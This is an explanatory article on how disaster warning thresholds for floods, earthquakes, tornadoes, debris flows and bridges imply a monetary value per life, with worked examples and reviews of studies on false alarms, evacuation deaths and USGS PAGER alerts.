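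Earthquakes are harder to forecast, so the probabilities are lower. After a moderate earthquake, the chance of another at least as large is 2% to 5%, according to *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009). Few of those second earthquakes are disasters. In L'Aquila, Italy, three months of small tremors preceded the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that killed 309 people on 6 April 2009. Prosecutors later charged scientists and officials over the deaths.

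Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, in *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, applied the cost-loss rule to the risk late on the evening before the earthquake. They valued a life at €1 million and put the cost of evacuation at €500 per person per day, so evacuating someone for a day is worthwhile only if their chance of dying that day exceeds 1 in 2,000. The forecast risk was below that threshold, even for people in the weaker buildings. van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, conclude from the same case that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

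A different forecast can reverse this conclusion. In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) used a model that also tracks the proportion of larger tremors, which rose before the L'Aquila earthquake. Its estimate of the daily probability of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake reached 0.45%, about 50 times the figure from standard models. With a life valued at $1 million and evacuation costing $50 per person per day, the benefits of evacuating the most fragile buildings exceeded the costs three days before the earthquake.

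Gulia and colleagues made this calculation in hindsight. They say the model still needs testing on other sequences of tremors, including those not followed by a large earthquake. Even at its peak, the forecast probability of such an earthquake that day was below 1%. Still, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 50, so people who argue only about the VSL may be overlooking a bigger disagreement over the forecasts.

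### Weights inside a forecasting model

In machine learning, developers can build the trade-off into the model itself. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into types such as "flood" and "no flood", learns by reducing a penalty for its errors on past cases. Developers can make it penalise each miss *w* times as heavily as each false alarm. If the true probability of a flood is *p*, a warning carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, for the chance that it is a false alarm. Silence carries an average penalty of *w* × *p*, for the chance of a miss. The classifier does better to warn when

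*w* × *p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *w*)

Equal weights (a weight of 1) put the alert threshold at 50%, a weight of 9 puts it at 10%, and a weight of 39 puts it at 2.5%. In the first town, these weights imply $4.5 million, $24.5 million and $99.5 million per life, the same values as the corresponding thresholds. To match a VSL of $13.7 million, developers would need a weight of about 4.7. A developer who leaves the weight at the software's default of 1 has still set a value per life, which is $4.5 million in the first town.

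The result holds for a calibrated model, meaning one whose forecasts of 10% come true 10% of the time. Weighting spoils the calibration of the model's output. After training with a weight of 9, a model outputs 50% for a place where the true probability is 10%. An auditor who saw a cut-off of 50% and did not ask about the training would conclude that the town values a life at $4.5 million, when the right figure is $24.5 million.

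Tsai, Irvin and colleagues (2022) tried a very wide range of weights on real disasters in *Improving debris flow evacuation alerts in Taiwan using machine learning*. Taiwan orders people to evacuate when accumulated rainfall passes a threshold, which experts set between 200 and 600 millimetres for each area prone to debris flows. The researchers found that since 2010 this system had issued an alert before only 20% of the debris flows in official disaster reports. They collected hourly rainfall records for 104 debris flows and 533 harmless rainy periods between 2015 and 2020, then trained models to predict, every hour, whether a debris flow would happen in the next 12 hours. The best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

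On records not used to train the random forest, the official thresholds flagged 7.5% of the hours shortly before a debris flow, and about 18% of their alerts were correct. The random forest flagged 59% of those hours with about the same share of correct alerts. The test included only 15 debris flows, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The study's figures also show how steeply false alarms rise as the model catches more dangerous hours. When the random forest caught half of the dangerous hours, 23.5% of its alerts were correct, but when it caught 70%, only 8.4% were. The higher setting produced an average of 11 false alarms per correct alert, but moving from the lower setting to the higher one added about 30 false alarms for each additional correct alert. These are hourly predictions, and one evacuation can cover many hours, so the ratios do not translate directly into a value per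 life.

Tsai and colleagues then varied the weight on debris flows from 0.001 to 1,000. At the first town's costs, that range would run from $2 million to $2.5 billion per life. The error rates varied erratically, with no clear relation to the weight, probably because there were so few disasters to learn from. Tsai and colleagues judged the results useless for planning evacuations. Lowering the alert threshold of the finished model had the expected effect of catching more debris flows and causing more false alarms. An agency with few past disasters on record should probably train its model without extra weights and use the threshold to set the trade-off, since residents can also find it there.

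The choice of training data can also act as a weight. Tsai and colleagues could use harmless periods only from stations and years with a debris flow, which made up about a fifth of the total. If the other years were equally rainy, the full records would contain about five times as many harmless periods. Leaving them out has roughly the same effect on a model as penalising misses five times as heavily.

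### Several levels of warning

Most weather services choose among several warning levels, and the weather can turn out in several ways. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) extends the cost-loss rule, which covers two warnings and two outcomes, to any number of both. The method starts with a table of the loss from every combination of warning and outcome. For each possible warning, the system multiplies the loss from each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. It then issues the warning with the lowest total.

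They illustrate the method with rainfall in Devon, in south-west England, and two tables of hypothetical losses. One is for a typical member of the public, who pays for precautions and damage, and the other is for a forecaster, who is embarrassed when a warning is wrong. In each cell below, the first number is the public's loss and the second is the forecaster's.

| Warning | Very low rainfall | Low | Medium | High |
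|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 / 0 | 70 / 10 | 88 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Yellow | 4 / 20 | 38 / 0 | 46 / 10 | 52 / 70 |
| Amber | 12 / 50 | 28 / 10 | 31 / 0 | 34 / 10 |
| Red | 25 / 70 | 25 / 40 | 25 / 20 | 25 / 0 |

An unnecessary red warning carries a loss of 25 for the public and 70 for the forecaster. If the only choice were between green and red, and rainfall could only be very low or high, the public would want a red warning when the probability of high rainfall reached 25%, but the forecaster would wait for 41%. In the first town, the public's threshold implies $9.5 million per life and the forecaster's implies $5.6 million. A forecaster's fear of embarrassment could therefore lower the implied value of a life by about 40%, even if nobody considered that value when setting the threshold.

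With all four warnings available, the forecaster's table never produced a red warning, while the public's table produced one for each of the three highest forecast categories. Economou and colleagues compared both tables with an automatic tool that suggested warnings to Met Office forecasters. The tool behaved more like the forecaster's table, suggesting only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14. They also say that the tool's rule is not the best one for any table of losses. If so, no single value per life can explain its suggestions.

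The numbers in both tables are invented, and each one combines deaths and property damage. An agency that adopted the method would still have to decide how much of the 100 for an unexpected downpour represents deaths and how much represents property damage, but people could then challenge its figures.

### Guarding against the worst months

The cost-loss rule minimises the average loss, but many people care more about avoiding a catastrophe. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. A system set to minimise the average monthly loss raises false alarms on 8% of safe days and catches just under half of the events. A system set to minimise the loss in an exceptionally bad month raises false alarms on 23% of safe days and catches three quarters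 of the events. The second system accepts more false alarms because they add only small, steady costs, while missed events cause the very large monthly losses.

The alert threshold falls from a probability of 10% to about 3.5%. Someone who applied the ordinary formula to the lower threshold would conclude that the operator thinks a miss costs 28 times as much as protection. The operator actually thinks it costs ten times as much, and set the lower threshold out of fear of bad months. In the first town, the same mistake would turn a value of $24.5 million per life into one of about $70 million. Before inferring a value per life from a threshold, an auditor therefore needs to know whether the agency was trying to reduce average losses or extreme ones.

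Forecasts usually become less reliable as events become more extreme. Stephenson shows that when this happens, a warning system for very rare events can beat doing nothing, on average, only if it issues far fewer warnings than there are events. An agency that judged itself by average losses might therefore almost stop warning of the rarest floods. With a high value per life, events would have to be more extreme before this happened, because protection costs little relative to the loss. The analysis also assumes that events are independent, although Stephenson notes that extreme days often come in runs, which would make the worst months even worse.

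### Waiting for the next forecast

The simple rule treats each decision as final, but an agency can often wait for better information. Suppose the first town gets a flood forecast of 20% in the evening. By morning, the forecast will either fall to zero (a 60% chance) or rise to 50% (a 40% chance). Evacuating now costs $50 million. Waiting, and evacuating only if the forecast rises, costs $20 million on average. If a morning evacuation would work just as well, the town saves $30 million on average by waiting, without losing any more lives, even though 20% is above its threshold of 18%.

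A late evacuation usually saves fewer people. With a VSL of $13.7 million, waiting is still cheaper here even if a flood would then destroy all of the property and kill up to ten of the 20 people. At that limit, with a 20% chance of flood, the town would accept two expected deaths to save $30 million. An agency that delays to be more certain is therefore trading lives against money, just as it does when it sets a threshold. A town that does not evacuate at 20% may only be waiting for the morning forecast, so we cannot conclude from the simple formula that it values a life at less than $12 million.

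Marzocchi and Woo give a rule for deciding whether to evacuate now or wait during a volcanic crisis. Once the probability of an eruption passes the threshold, officials should estimate how many more people would still be in danger when the volcano erupted if the evacuation started after the next scientific bulletin. If the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, and the cost-loss ratio is 10%, they should evacuate at once when waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of residents behind. Around Naples, where blocked roads could stop traffic, a delay of a day or two might leave that many behind.

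*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a program for managers of ageing bridges. At each step, the program compares the cost of closing the bridge now with the cost of keeping it open until the next sensor readings. The second cost includes the risk of a collapse in the meantime and the average cost of later decisions, estimated by simulating many possible sets of future readings. The program then picks the threshold with the lowest expected total cost and recalculates it when real readings arrive. The costs include rebuilding, detours, lost time and €1.67 million for each death.

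For a steel lifting bridge in Sweden, a threshold fixed at the start led to an expected cost of €3.31 million, and updating it reduced the cost to €1.287 million. The updated threshold also triggered a warning in month 24, while the fixed one took at least 50 months. Both costs are model estimates. The Swedish test also used later measurements in place of predicted ones, so the program had information that a bridge manager would not have had at the time.

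The second test is more realistic because the program had to predict future readings from past ones. On a cable-stayed bridge in China, it called for a warning about one cable in month 53, before inspectors found broken wires there in the sixth year. It raised no alarm about a sound cable that Li and colleagues used for comparison, but two cables are not much evidence.

Even with a better-timed warning, the alert threshold still depends on the monetary value assigned to a death. Li and colleagues found that the best threshold falls as rebuilding and deaths make up a larger share of the total cost. They valued a death at €1.67 million in both Sweden and China, but an hour of a traveller's time at €15 in Sweden and €5.70 in China. One death is therefore equivalent to about 111,000 hours of delay on the Swedish bridge and 293,000 on the Chinese one.

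## What false alarms cost in money and in later deaths

People who have sat through several needless warnings may ignore the next one, and some people die during evacuations. The cost-loss rule omits both kinds of death because it counts only the cost of acting on a false alarm. Under that rule, lowering the alert threshold always appears to save lives, and an agency only has to decide how much to pay for each one. Once those deaths are counted, an agency that lowers its threshold far enough can lose lives as well as money.

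### When people remember the last alarm

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986) presents a method for setting the alert threshold that accounts for people's memory of past alerts. The model first estimates how often the system detects a real danger, how often it raises a false alert and how much notice it gives. It then estimates how many people will respond, given what they remember of earlier alerts, and how much harm they avoid in the time they have. Lowering the threshold gives people more time, but it also produces more false alerts, so fewer people respond.

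Her example was fire alarms in buildings. According to Sättele, Bründl and Straub, in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, she modelled both how people really respond and how they ought to respond if they weighed the chance that the alarm was false.

In a hypothetical example, 100 fires would each kill one sleeping resident. A sensitive smoke alarm also goes off for burnt toast, so only 60% of the residents respond to it. Of those, 95% have enough time to get out, so the alarm saves 57 people. A less sensitive alarm gets a response from 90%, but only 80% of those have enough time, so it saves 72. Because the sensitive alarm saves fewer people, no value placed on a life would justify choosing it.

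Paté-Cornell (2004) points out in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that missed hazards also damage trust. An agency that raises its alert threshold to win back trust may lose it again after the first flood without a warning.

Later deaths can go into the cost-loss rule directly. Let *k* be the number of later deaths that each false alarm causes, with the other letters as before. The threshold becomes

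*p*\* = (*C* + *kV*) ÷ (*D* + *NV* + *kV*)

Evacuating the first town costs $50 million and, if the flood comes, saves 20 lives and $10 million of property. Suppose each needless evacuation causes one more death next time because some people stay at home, so *k* is 1. At $13.7 million per life, this raises the threshold for evacuating only from 18% to 21%.

The change matters more at high values per life. Under the simple rule, the threshold falls towards zero as the value per life rises. When later deaths are counted, it cannot fall below *k* ÷ (*N* + *k*), or 4.8%, so even a town that gave lives strict priority over money would not evacuate on a 4% forecast. A 10% threshold implies a value of $44.5 million per life if officials account for later deaths from false alarms, compared with $24.5 million under the simple rule.

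### How the best threshold reaches 58%

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, start with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is $60 divided by $600, or 10%. The boy should therefore cry wolf even if he thinks a wolf is only 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

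To model such villagers, Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who comply with a warning equals the probability at which the agency issues it. If the agency warns at 30%, 30% of people act. They also assume that forecasts are reliable and that every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. A threshold *t* then catches a share 1 − *t*² of floods. If protective action costs almost nothing, the agency should choose the threshold that maximizes *t* × (1 − *t*²).

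| Alert threshold | Floods with a warning | People who comply | Share of losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 36% | 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 10% | 95% | 9% |

The best threshold is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%. When action does cost something, with a cost-loss ratio of *c*, it is

*p*\* = (2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)) ÷ 3

This gives a threshold of 58% for a cost-loss ratio of 1%, 59% for 10% and 67% for 50%. The value per life therefore has almost no effect on the threshold. If the first town's residents behaved like this, the town would evacuate at 60% if it valued a life at $13.7 million, and at 58% for $137 million. An outsider who applied the simple formula to the 60% threshold would conclude that the town valued a life at only $3.7 million.

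At the time, the UK's severe weather warning service issued "early warnings" when the probability reached 60%. That threshold would seem far too high under the ordinary rule, because severe weather usually has a low cost-loss ratio. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance with warnings could justify it.

The match with 58% is weak support because Roulston and Smith chose their compliance rule for simplicity and acknowledge that forecasters know little about how compliance actually works. The rule is also harsh, since at a threshold of 10%, 90% of people in their model would ignore warnings even though more than half of the warnings would come true.

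They also test milder and harsher versions, in which compliance is the warning threshold *t* raised to a power λ (lambda). With λ = 0.2, people are fairly tolerant of false alarms, and 40% still act on warnings issued at 1%. The best threshold for a cost-loss ratio of 1% is then about 30%, which cuts the average cost by more than half compared with warning at 1%. Dangerous weather is rare, so most forecasts of it give low probabilities. A threshold of 60% would then be best only if people were very intolerant, with λ perhaps above 3, so that only about one in five would act on warnings issued at 60%. Even then, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because forecasts with probabilities high enough to make such people act are very rare.

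Roulston and Smith would prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and let users decide. That suits a farmer deciding whether to move livestock, but a town still has to choose the probability at which it will open the shelters and stop the trains.

### What US tornadoes show

The best evidence that false alarms lead to later deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared places in the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they ran a regression to estimate the ratio's effect on casualties while holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

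The result held for ratios measured over different areas and periods. A fall in the national ratio over those years cut deaths by an estimated 4% to 11%.

Their most useful finding for setting thresholds is that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size on casualties. The National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms and missing more tornadoes. If that is right, its warning threshold was already close to the one that minimized deaths. Raising the threshold slightly from there would cause almost no additional deaths and would spare many people a needless trip to the basement. Keeping the threshold that minimizes deaths makes sense only if an agency puts an extremely high value on each life.

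The study compares places, and its regression may not control for all the differences between them. For example, where tornadoes are hard to see on radar, forecasters may issue both more false alarms and worse warnings, and the worse warnings could explain some of the deaths.

Simmons and Sutter themselves note that earlier researchers had found little evidence of a false-alarm effect. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, asked coastal residents in the Carolinas about Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which threatened them within two months of each other in 1996. Earlier false alarms had little influence on their decisions about whether to evacuate. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in US counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but that their own estimates of how often local warnings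 were false bore little relation to the actual rate.

The disagreement is probably partly due to differences between the hazards. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see that it narrowly missed them, so they may not regard the evacuation as a mistake. A tornado warning lasts minutes and often ends without explanation.

A survey that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect a fall in sheltering that would cause a serious number of extra deaths. Suppose that people who ignore a tornado warning are ten times as likely to die as those who take shelter. If the share taking shelter falls from 80% to 75%, deaths rise by 16%, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey comparing two groups of 200 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so it could easily miss that five-point fall.

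The evidence suggests that false alarms make people modestly less likely to respond to tornado warnings, but the drop is far smaller than the collapse in compliance that produces a 58% threshold. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect, is similarly cautious in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, saying that a lot of research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms.

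Agencies can also raise compliance without raising the threshold. *Associations between early warning message completeness, reception mode, and protective action* (Eze, Sabela-Rikhotso and Siegmund, 2026) surveyed 535 people in four communities in Ethiopia and South Africa. Those who received a warning directly were more likely to act than those who heard it second-hand, and they reported more complete information, such as when and where the hazard would strike and what to do. The survey cannot show that the fuller information led them to act, since people who receive warnings directly may differ in other ways. GDPC's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All*, which draws on 15 studies in 14 countries, finds that the response depends on trust and on whether people are able to act, as well as on the technology.

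Another option is to send doubtful alerts only to experts. Sensors on an unstable slope above the Swiss village of Preonzo alerted specialists at a deliberately low threshold, and the specialists decided whether to evacuate the factories below. Sättele and colleagues assume that frequent alerts do not make such a team less attentive. That seems reasonable for a few specialists watching one mountain, but less so for a control room that receives hundreds of alerts a day.

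### What an unneeded warning costs

For a short warning, the main cost is people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* (Sutter and Erickson, 2010) applies this idea to the United States, where forecasters used to warn whole counties and now warn the area in the storm's path. Suppose that a 30-minute warning covers 200,000 people, half of them take shelter, and an hour of their time is worth $20. The warning costs 100,000 × 0.5 hours × $20 = $1 million. At $13.7 million per life, such warnings are worth issuing if they save about one life for every 14 issued. If forecasters can halve the area without leaving out anyone in danger, they halve the cost, and saving one life for every 27 warnings is enough.

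Evacuations cost more because they stop work for days. At Preonzo in May 2012, most sensors indicated on 6 May that the slope would collapse the next day. The authorities ordered an evacuation on 7 May and cancelled it a day later, when the slope slowed down. About 300,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May. The first evacuation was a false alarm by the usual definition, though the forecast was only eight days early.

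Sättele and colleagues simulated how two kinds of expert would have handled the crisis. The cautious experts evacuated when 20% of the original sensors predicted a collapse the next day, or when fewer than six sensors still worked. The tolerant experts waited for 50%, or for fewer than three working sensors. The tolerant experts' evacuations cost as little as 215,000 Swiss francs on average, but their chance of clearing the site on the day of the collapse never exceeded 85%, regardless of how many sensors they had. The cautious experts were more likely to clear the site that day, but their evacuations cost more.

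Suppose the cautious experts spent twice as much and never missed the collapse, and that a missed collapse would have killed ten people in the factories. The extra 215,000 francs would prevent 1.5 expected deaths, at about 143,000 francs each. Caution cost little because only a few businesses had to close and the slope was almost certain to fall.

The cost of a warning that covers a whole coast is harder to measure. In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, Japan issued its first advisory about a possible megaquake along the Nankai Trough, off its Pacific coast. For a week the government asked residents to be ready, and many tourists cancelled their trips. Adding up lost hotel bookings would overstate the national cost, because some families went elsewhere or travelled later. Similarly, stopping a factory for an hour reduces its total output only if workers cannot make up the lost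 production.

No megaquake came, but the authorities had put its chance during that week at only about one in several hundred. They expected almost every such advisory to end without a disaster, so one quiet week is no evidence that they were wrong. If the chance was 1 in 200 and better preparation would have saved 10,000 people in a megaquake, the advisory prevented 50 expected deaths, worth $685 million at $13.7 million each. On those assumptions, issuing it was a good decision only if its true cost was below $685 million.

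### When the evacuation kills

Paté-Cornell includes the danger of a mass evacuation among the costs of a false alert. In September 2005, as Hurricane Rita approached, a bus evacuating care-home residents from the Houston area caught fire near Dallas, and 23 people died. The storm came ashore further east and largely spared Houston.

Such deaths happen whether or not the hazard arrives, so a lower threshold causes more of them. Suppose the first town evacuates 50,000 people and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on the way or in a shelter. Each evacuation then causes an average of 0.5 deaths. At a 10% threshold, the town evacuates ten times for each flood, so five people die in evacuations for every 20 saved from the flood. At 2.5%, it evacuates 40 times for each flood, so evacuations kill as many people as they save. Below 2.5%, they kill more than they save.

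An estimate of what the town pays per life saved should subtract these deaths. At a 10% threshold, the net cost is $490 million per flood and the warnings save 15 lives rather than 20, which comes to $32.7 million per life. If each false alarm also causes one later death through lost trust, the figure rises to $81.7 million. Counting injuries raises it further.

Using one threshold for everyone may also be wrong. Suppose that moving 100 frail people out of a care home would kill one of them on average, while a flood would kill 20 if they stayed. Moving them saves lives on average only if the flood is more than 5% likely, twice the limit for the town as a whole. If the home has a dry upper floor, carrying residents upstairs may be safer than putting them on a bus.

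### How far warnings reduce deaths

All these calculations depend on the assumption that warnings save lives when the hazard does come. UN agencies support this with comparisons between countries. *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025), from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), puts disaster mortality nearly six times as high in countries with limited warning systems as in those with more comprehensive ones. The United Nations' *EarlyWarnings FastFacts* (2025) gives a factor of eight for a similar comparison.

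Neither ratio shows how many deaths the warnings prevented. Countries with good warning systems also tend to have stronger buildings, better roads and more hospitals, which save lives in a flood. UNDRR itself finds that countries with more advanced strategies for reducing disaster risk have more comprehensive warning systems, and those strategies should save lives in other ways too.

The trend over time has the same weakness. According to Nautilus, reported weather disasters rose almost fivefold between 1970 and 2019 while deaths fell to a third, so deaths per reported disaster fell to about a fifteenth. The World Meteorological Organization attributes the fall in deaths partly to warnings. But governments and aid agencies now record many small disasters that they would have missed in 1970, which makes the average disaster look less deadly.

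The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, set out to examine the evidence more strictly. In *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems*, Kumah announced a systematic review, which searches for all relevant studies and selects them by fixed rules. Its questions included which parts of a warning system are associated with fewer deaths and whether the systems are cost-effective. Kumah already called the systems "proven, cost-effective" in the announcement, which was premature because the review had not yet answered either question.

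The review, now published, included only 111 of the roughly 25,000 studies its researchers found on early warnings, according to Gavin White in *Do early warning systems work?* (2026). White, who works for a partnership that promotes early warnings, admits that people in the field rarely question the assumption that better warnings save lives. His answer, given in the article's full title, is "It depends...". The review covers extreme weather and climate, so it cannot settle the question for earthquakes or volcanoes.

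Economic studies are no more decisive. *Economic Evidence for Proactive Management of Extreme Weather Disaster Risks* (Lynch, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of whether warnings and many other kinds of measures against extreme weather are worth their cost. Fifteen were favourable, 15 were mixed, one was unfavourable and one was unclear. The studies differed too much to combine into one estimate, and their conclusions often depended on choices such as the discount rate and which benefits to count. Lynch also reviewed 23 studies, two of them among the 32, of what people would pay for protection. All 23 found some demand, which shows that people want protection but not that it works.

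Some of the best-known figures cover only property. Kumah cites a Global Commission on Adaptation estimate that 24 hours' notice can reduce damage by 30%. An agency cannot assume that deaths fall by the same share, because people, unlike houses, can leave before a flood arrives.

Warning systems are cheap enough that even weak evidence can justify building one. The UN's plan to cover everyone by the end of 2027 called for $3.1 billion over five years, or $620 million a year. If a life is valued at $13.7 million, the plan would have to prevent 46 deaths a year worldwide to justify that spending. At $143,000, the lowest value in the review of disaster studies, it would have to prevent about 4,300. *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (Global Issues, 2026) says that 136 countries reported having a system that covers several hazards by November 2026, 17 more than in March 2025.

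The UN's budget covers forecasts, messages and preparation, but not the working days people lose each time they act on a warning. The number of days lost depends on the alert threshold. To set the threshold well, a country needs to know how many people would respond to warnings issued at 10% and how many at 30%, and it can't learn this from comparisons of national death rates.

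## Alert scales and risk indices that set deaths beside dollars

An alert threshold can also apply to the harm a disaster has probably already done. After a large earthquake anywhere in the world, the US Geological Survey's PAGER system (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response) estimates the deaths and economic losses, usually within half an hour. It uses both estimates to set one alert colour, without adding them together. FEMA's National Risk Index, which rates US counties by their danger from natural hazards, uses a published dollar value per life to combine deaths with economic losses.

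### From shaking map to coloured alert

Before PAGER, duty seismologists judged an earthquake's impact mainly by experience and intuition, according to USGS's *PAGER* (2010). Now, once they have its location and magnitude, a program called ShakeMap estimates how strongly the ground shook in each place. It uses instrument readings, reports from people who felt the earthquake, the size of the fault and the type of ground, since soft soil shakes more than rock. PAGER then combines these estimates with a world population map to count the people exposed to each level of shaking.

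Separate models for each country or region convert those counts into deaths and economic losses, using the record of past earthquakes there. Nobody has a worldwide list of buildings and their values, so Jaiswal and Wald (2011), in *Rapid Estimation of the Economic Consequences of Global Earthquakes*, start from national output instead. For each level of shaking,

loss = people exposed × GDP per person × correction factor × share of value lost

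The correction factor allows for the gap between a country's yearly output and the total value of its buildings and other assets. The share of value lost depends on the quality of the country's construction. With Jaiswal and Wald's settings, severe shaking (intensity 8) destroys about 0.6% of the exposed value in Japan and 4.7% in Turkey.

Each of the two estimates gets its own colour.

| Colour | Suggested response | Estimated deaths | Estimated losses |
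|---|---|---|---|
| Green | None | 0 | Under $1 million |
| Yellow | Local or regional | 1–99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Orange | National | 100–999 | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Red | International | 1,000 or more | $1 billion or more |

The higher colour becomes the overall alert, which determines whom USGS notifies directly. Green and yellow alerts go out automatically. Seismologists check orange and red ones first, which can add 10 to 30 minutes or more, according to USGS's *PAGER FAQ*.

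### Whether the scale values a life at $1 million

Each dollar threshold is $1 million times the matching death threshold. This ratio looks like a value per life, and it is low compared with the figure of about $14 million that other US agencies use.

USGS says that it is not valuing life or equating 1,000 lives with $1 billion, and it gives two reasons. First, it estimates deaths and economic losses independently, so an earthquake that it expects to kill more than 100 people gets at least an orange alert, however little it destroys. Second, it based the thresholds on how governments and aid agencies had responded to past earthquakes.

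The scale needs both measures because earthquakes do different kinds of harm in different places. *Earthquake impact scale* (Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2011) explains that deaths, injuries and homelessness drive the international response where buildings collapse easily, but the response depends more on financial and social disruption where buildings are strong and few people die. A scale based only on deaths would give a low alert to a very costly earthquake in California with few deaths.

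Loss records support the agency's account. Jaiswal and Wald report that earthquakes killed nearly 600,000 people between 1980 and 2008 and caused more than $400 billion in losses, or roughly $670,000 per death. The thresholds are therefore close to the worldwide ratio of losses to deaths in past earthquakes, but that ratio doesn't show how much money anyone would trade for a life.

Losses per death averaged about $373 million in the United States, $21 million in Japan and $61,000 in Pakistan. At those averages, an earthquake that just reached the $1 billion threshold would kill about three people in the United States and 16,000 in Pakistan. The alert colour therefore usually depends on losses in rich countries and on deaths in poor ones. The Chilean earthquake of February 2010, which killed 486 people, would have been orange for deaths but red for losses.

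Inflation also gradually changes the ratio. Unless USGS raises the dollar thresholds, less and less real damage will be enough for a red alert, while the death threshold stays at 1,000.

### When responders act on the colour

PAGER never adds deaths to dollars, as USGS says, but an agency that allocates help by alert colour still trades one off against the other. The four hypothetical earthquakes below show how. For comparison, the last column gives a total that counts each death as $13.7 million.

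| Earthquake | Deaths | Losses | Overall alert | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $100 million | Orange | $100 million |
| B | 99 | $99 million | Yellow | $1.5 billion |
| C | 999 | $999 million | Orange | $14.7 billion |
| D | 1,000 | $60 million | Red | $13.8 billion |

Suppose an agency has one team, sends it wherever the colour is higher, and would prevent the same share of the harm in each place. If A and B happen together, the team goes to A. The agency gives up protecting 99 people to protect an extra $1 million of property, which implies a value of at most about $10,000 per life. If C and D happen together, the team goes to D, where there is one more death to prevent but $939 million less damage. This implies a value of at least $939 million per life.

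The alert colour depends only on the harm with the higher alert, whether deaths or economic losses, and it does not show differences within a band. No single dollar value per death is consistent with both rules. An earthquake that causes $1 billion of damage is red whether it kills nobody or 900 people.

Large earthquakes rarely coincide, so an agency is more likely to use the colour to decide whether to send help than to choose between earthquakes. That decision depends on how much harm the help can prevent. Suppose that a foreign team could save 5% of the people who would otherwise die but prevent only 1% of the losses. It would save 50 lives in an earthquake with 1,000 expected deaths, and prevent $10 million of losses in one with $1 billion expected. If the agency sends the team when it expects $1 billion of losses and no deaths, but not when it expects 999 deaths and little damage, it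 implicitly values a life at no more than about $200,000.

USGS could reply that this agency is misusing the alert. Its FAQ states that the colours do not rank earthquakes by importance and tells users to apply their own judgment. USGS also publishes separate estimates of deaths and economic losses, so a rescue service can use the first and an insurer the second. Problems arise when a procedure uses only the overall colour, such as a rule that a team prepares to deploy at orange.

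Taking the higher alert is a sensible rule for deciding whom to wake up, because a needless phone call does little harm and either deaths or economic losses can justify one. The rule works much less well for dividing a limited supply of help.

### How accurate the alerts are

PAGER produced 10,513 alerts from September 2010 to December 2025, according to *PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, 2026). In their final versions, 10,063 were green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red, or nearly five orange and three red alerts a year. When USGS applied the scale to 38 years of earlier earthquakes, it had found only one or two of each a year.

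Jaiswal, an engineer at USGS, puts PAGER's accuracy at 95%, mainly in separating earthquakes with little or no impact from serious ones. That distinction spares agencies from mobilising for hundreds of harmless earthquakes a year. But about 96% of the alerts were green. If roughly that share of the earthquakes really were harmless, labelling every earthquake green would have been about as accurate. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well PAGER handled the 450 alerts where the choice of colour mattered.

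USGS says its model estimates deaths to within an average factor of five to ten, and is more accurate for deadlier earthquakes. If the error is a factor of ten, an estimate of 300 deaths could mean anything from 30 to 3,000, a range that includes yellow, orange and red alerts.

Economic losses are even harder to estimate. Jaiswal reports that the estimates are more uncertain and seem to run too low, though reliable figures to check them against are scarce and some reported losses look biased. Jaiswal and Wald's model for Japan was typically off by about a factor of seven. If its central estimate was $300 million, the chance that the true losses fell in the orange band was only about 45%. USGS shows the likelihood of each colour along with the alert.

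Taking the higher of two uncertain estimates also makes overreaction more likely. Suppose the true deaths and losses are both just below their orange thresholds, and each estimate has a 40% chance of crossing its threshold by mistake. If the errors were independent, the chance of an orange alert would be 64%. The real chance would be lower, because both estimates use the same shaking map and tend to be wrong together.

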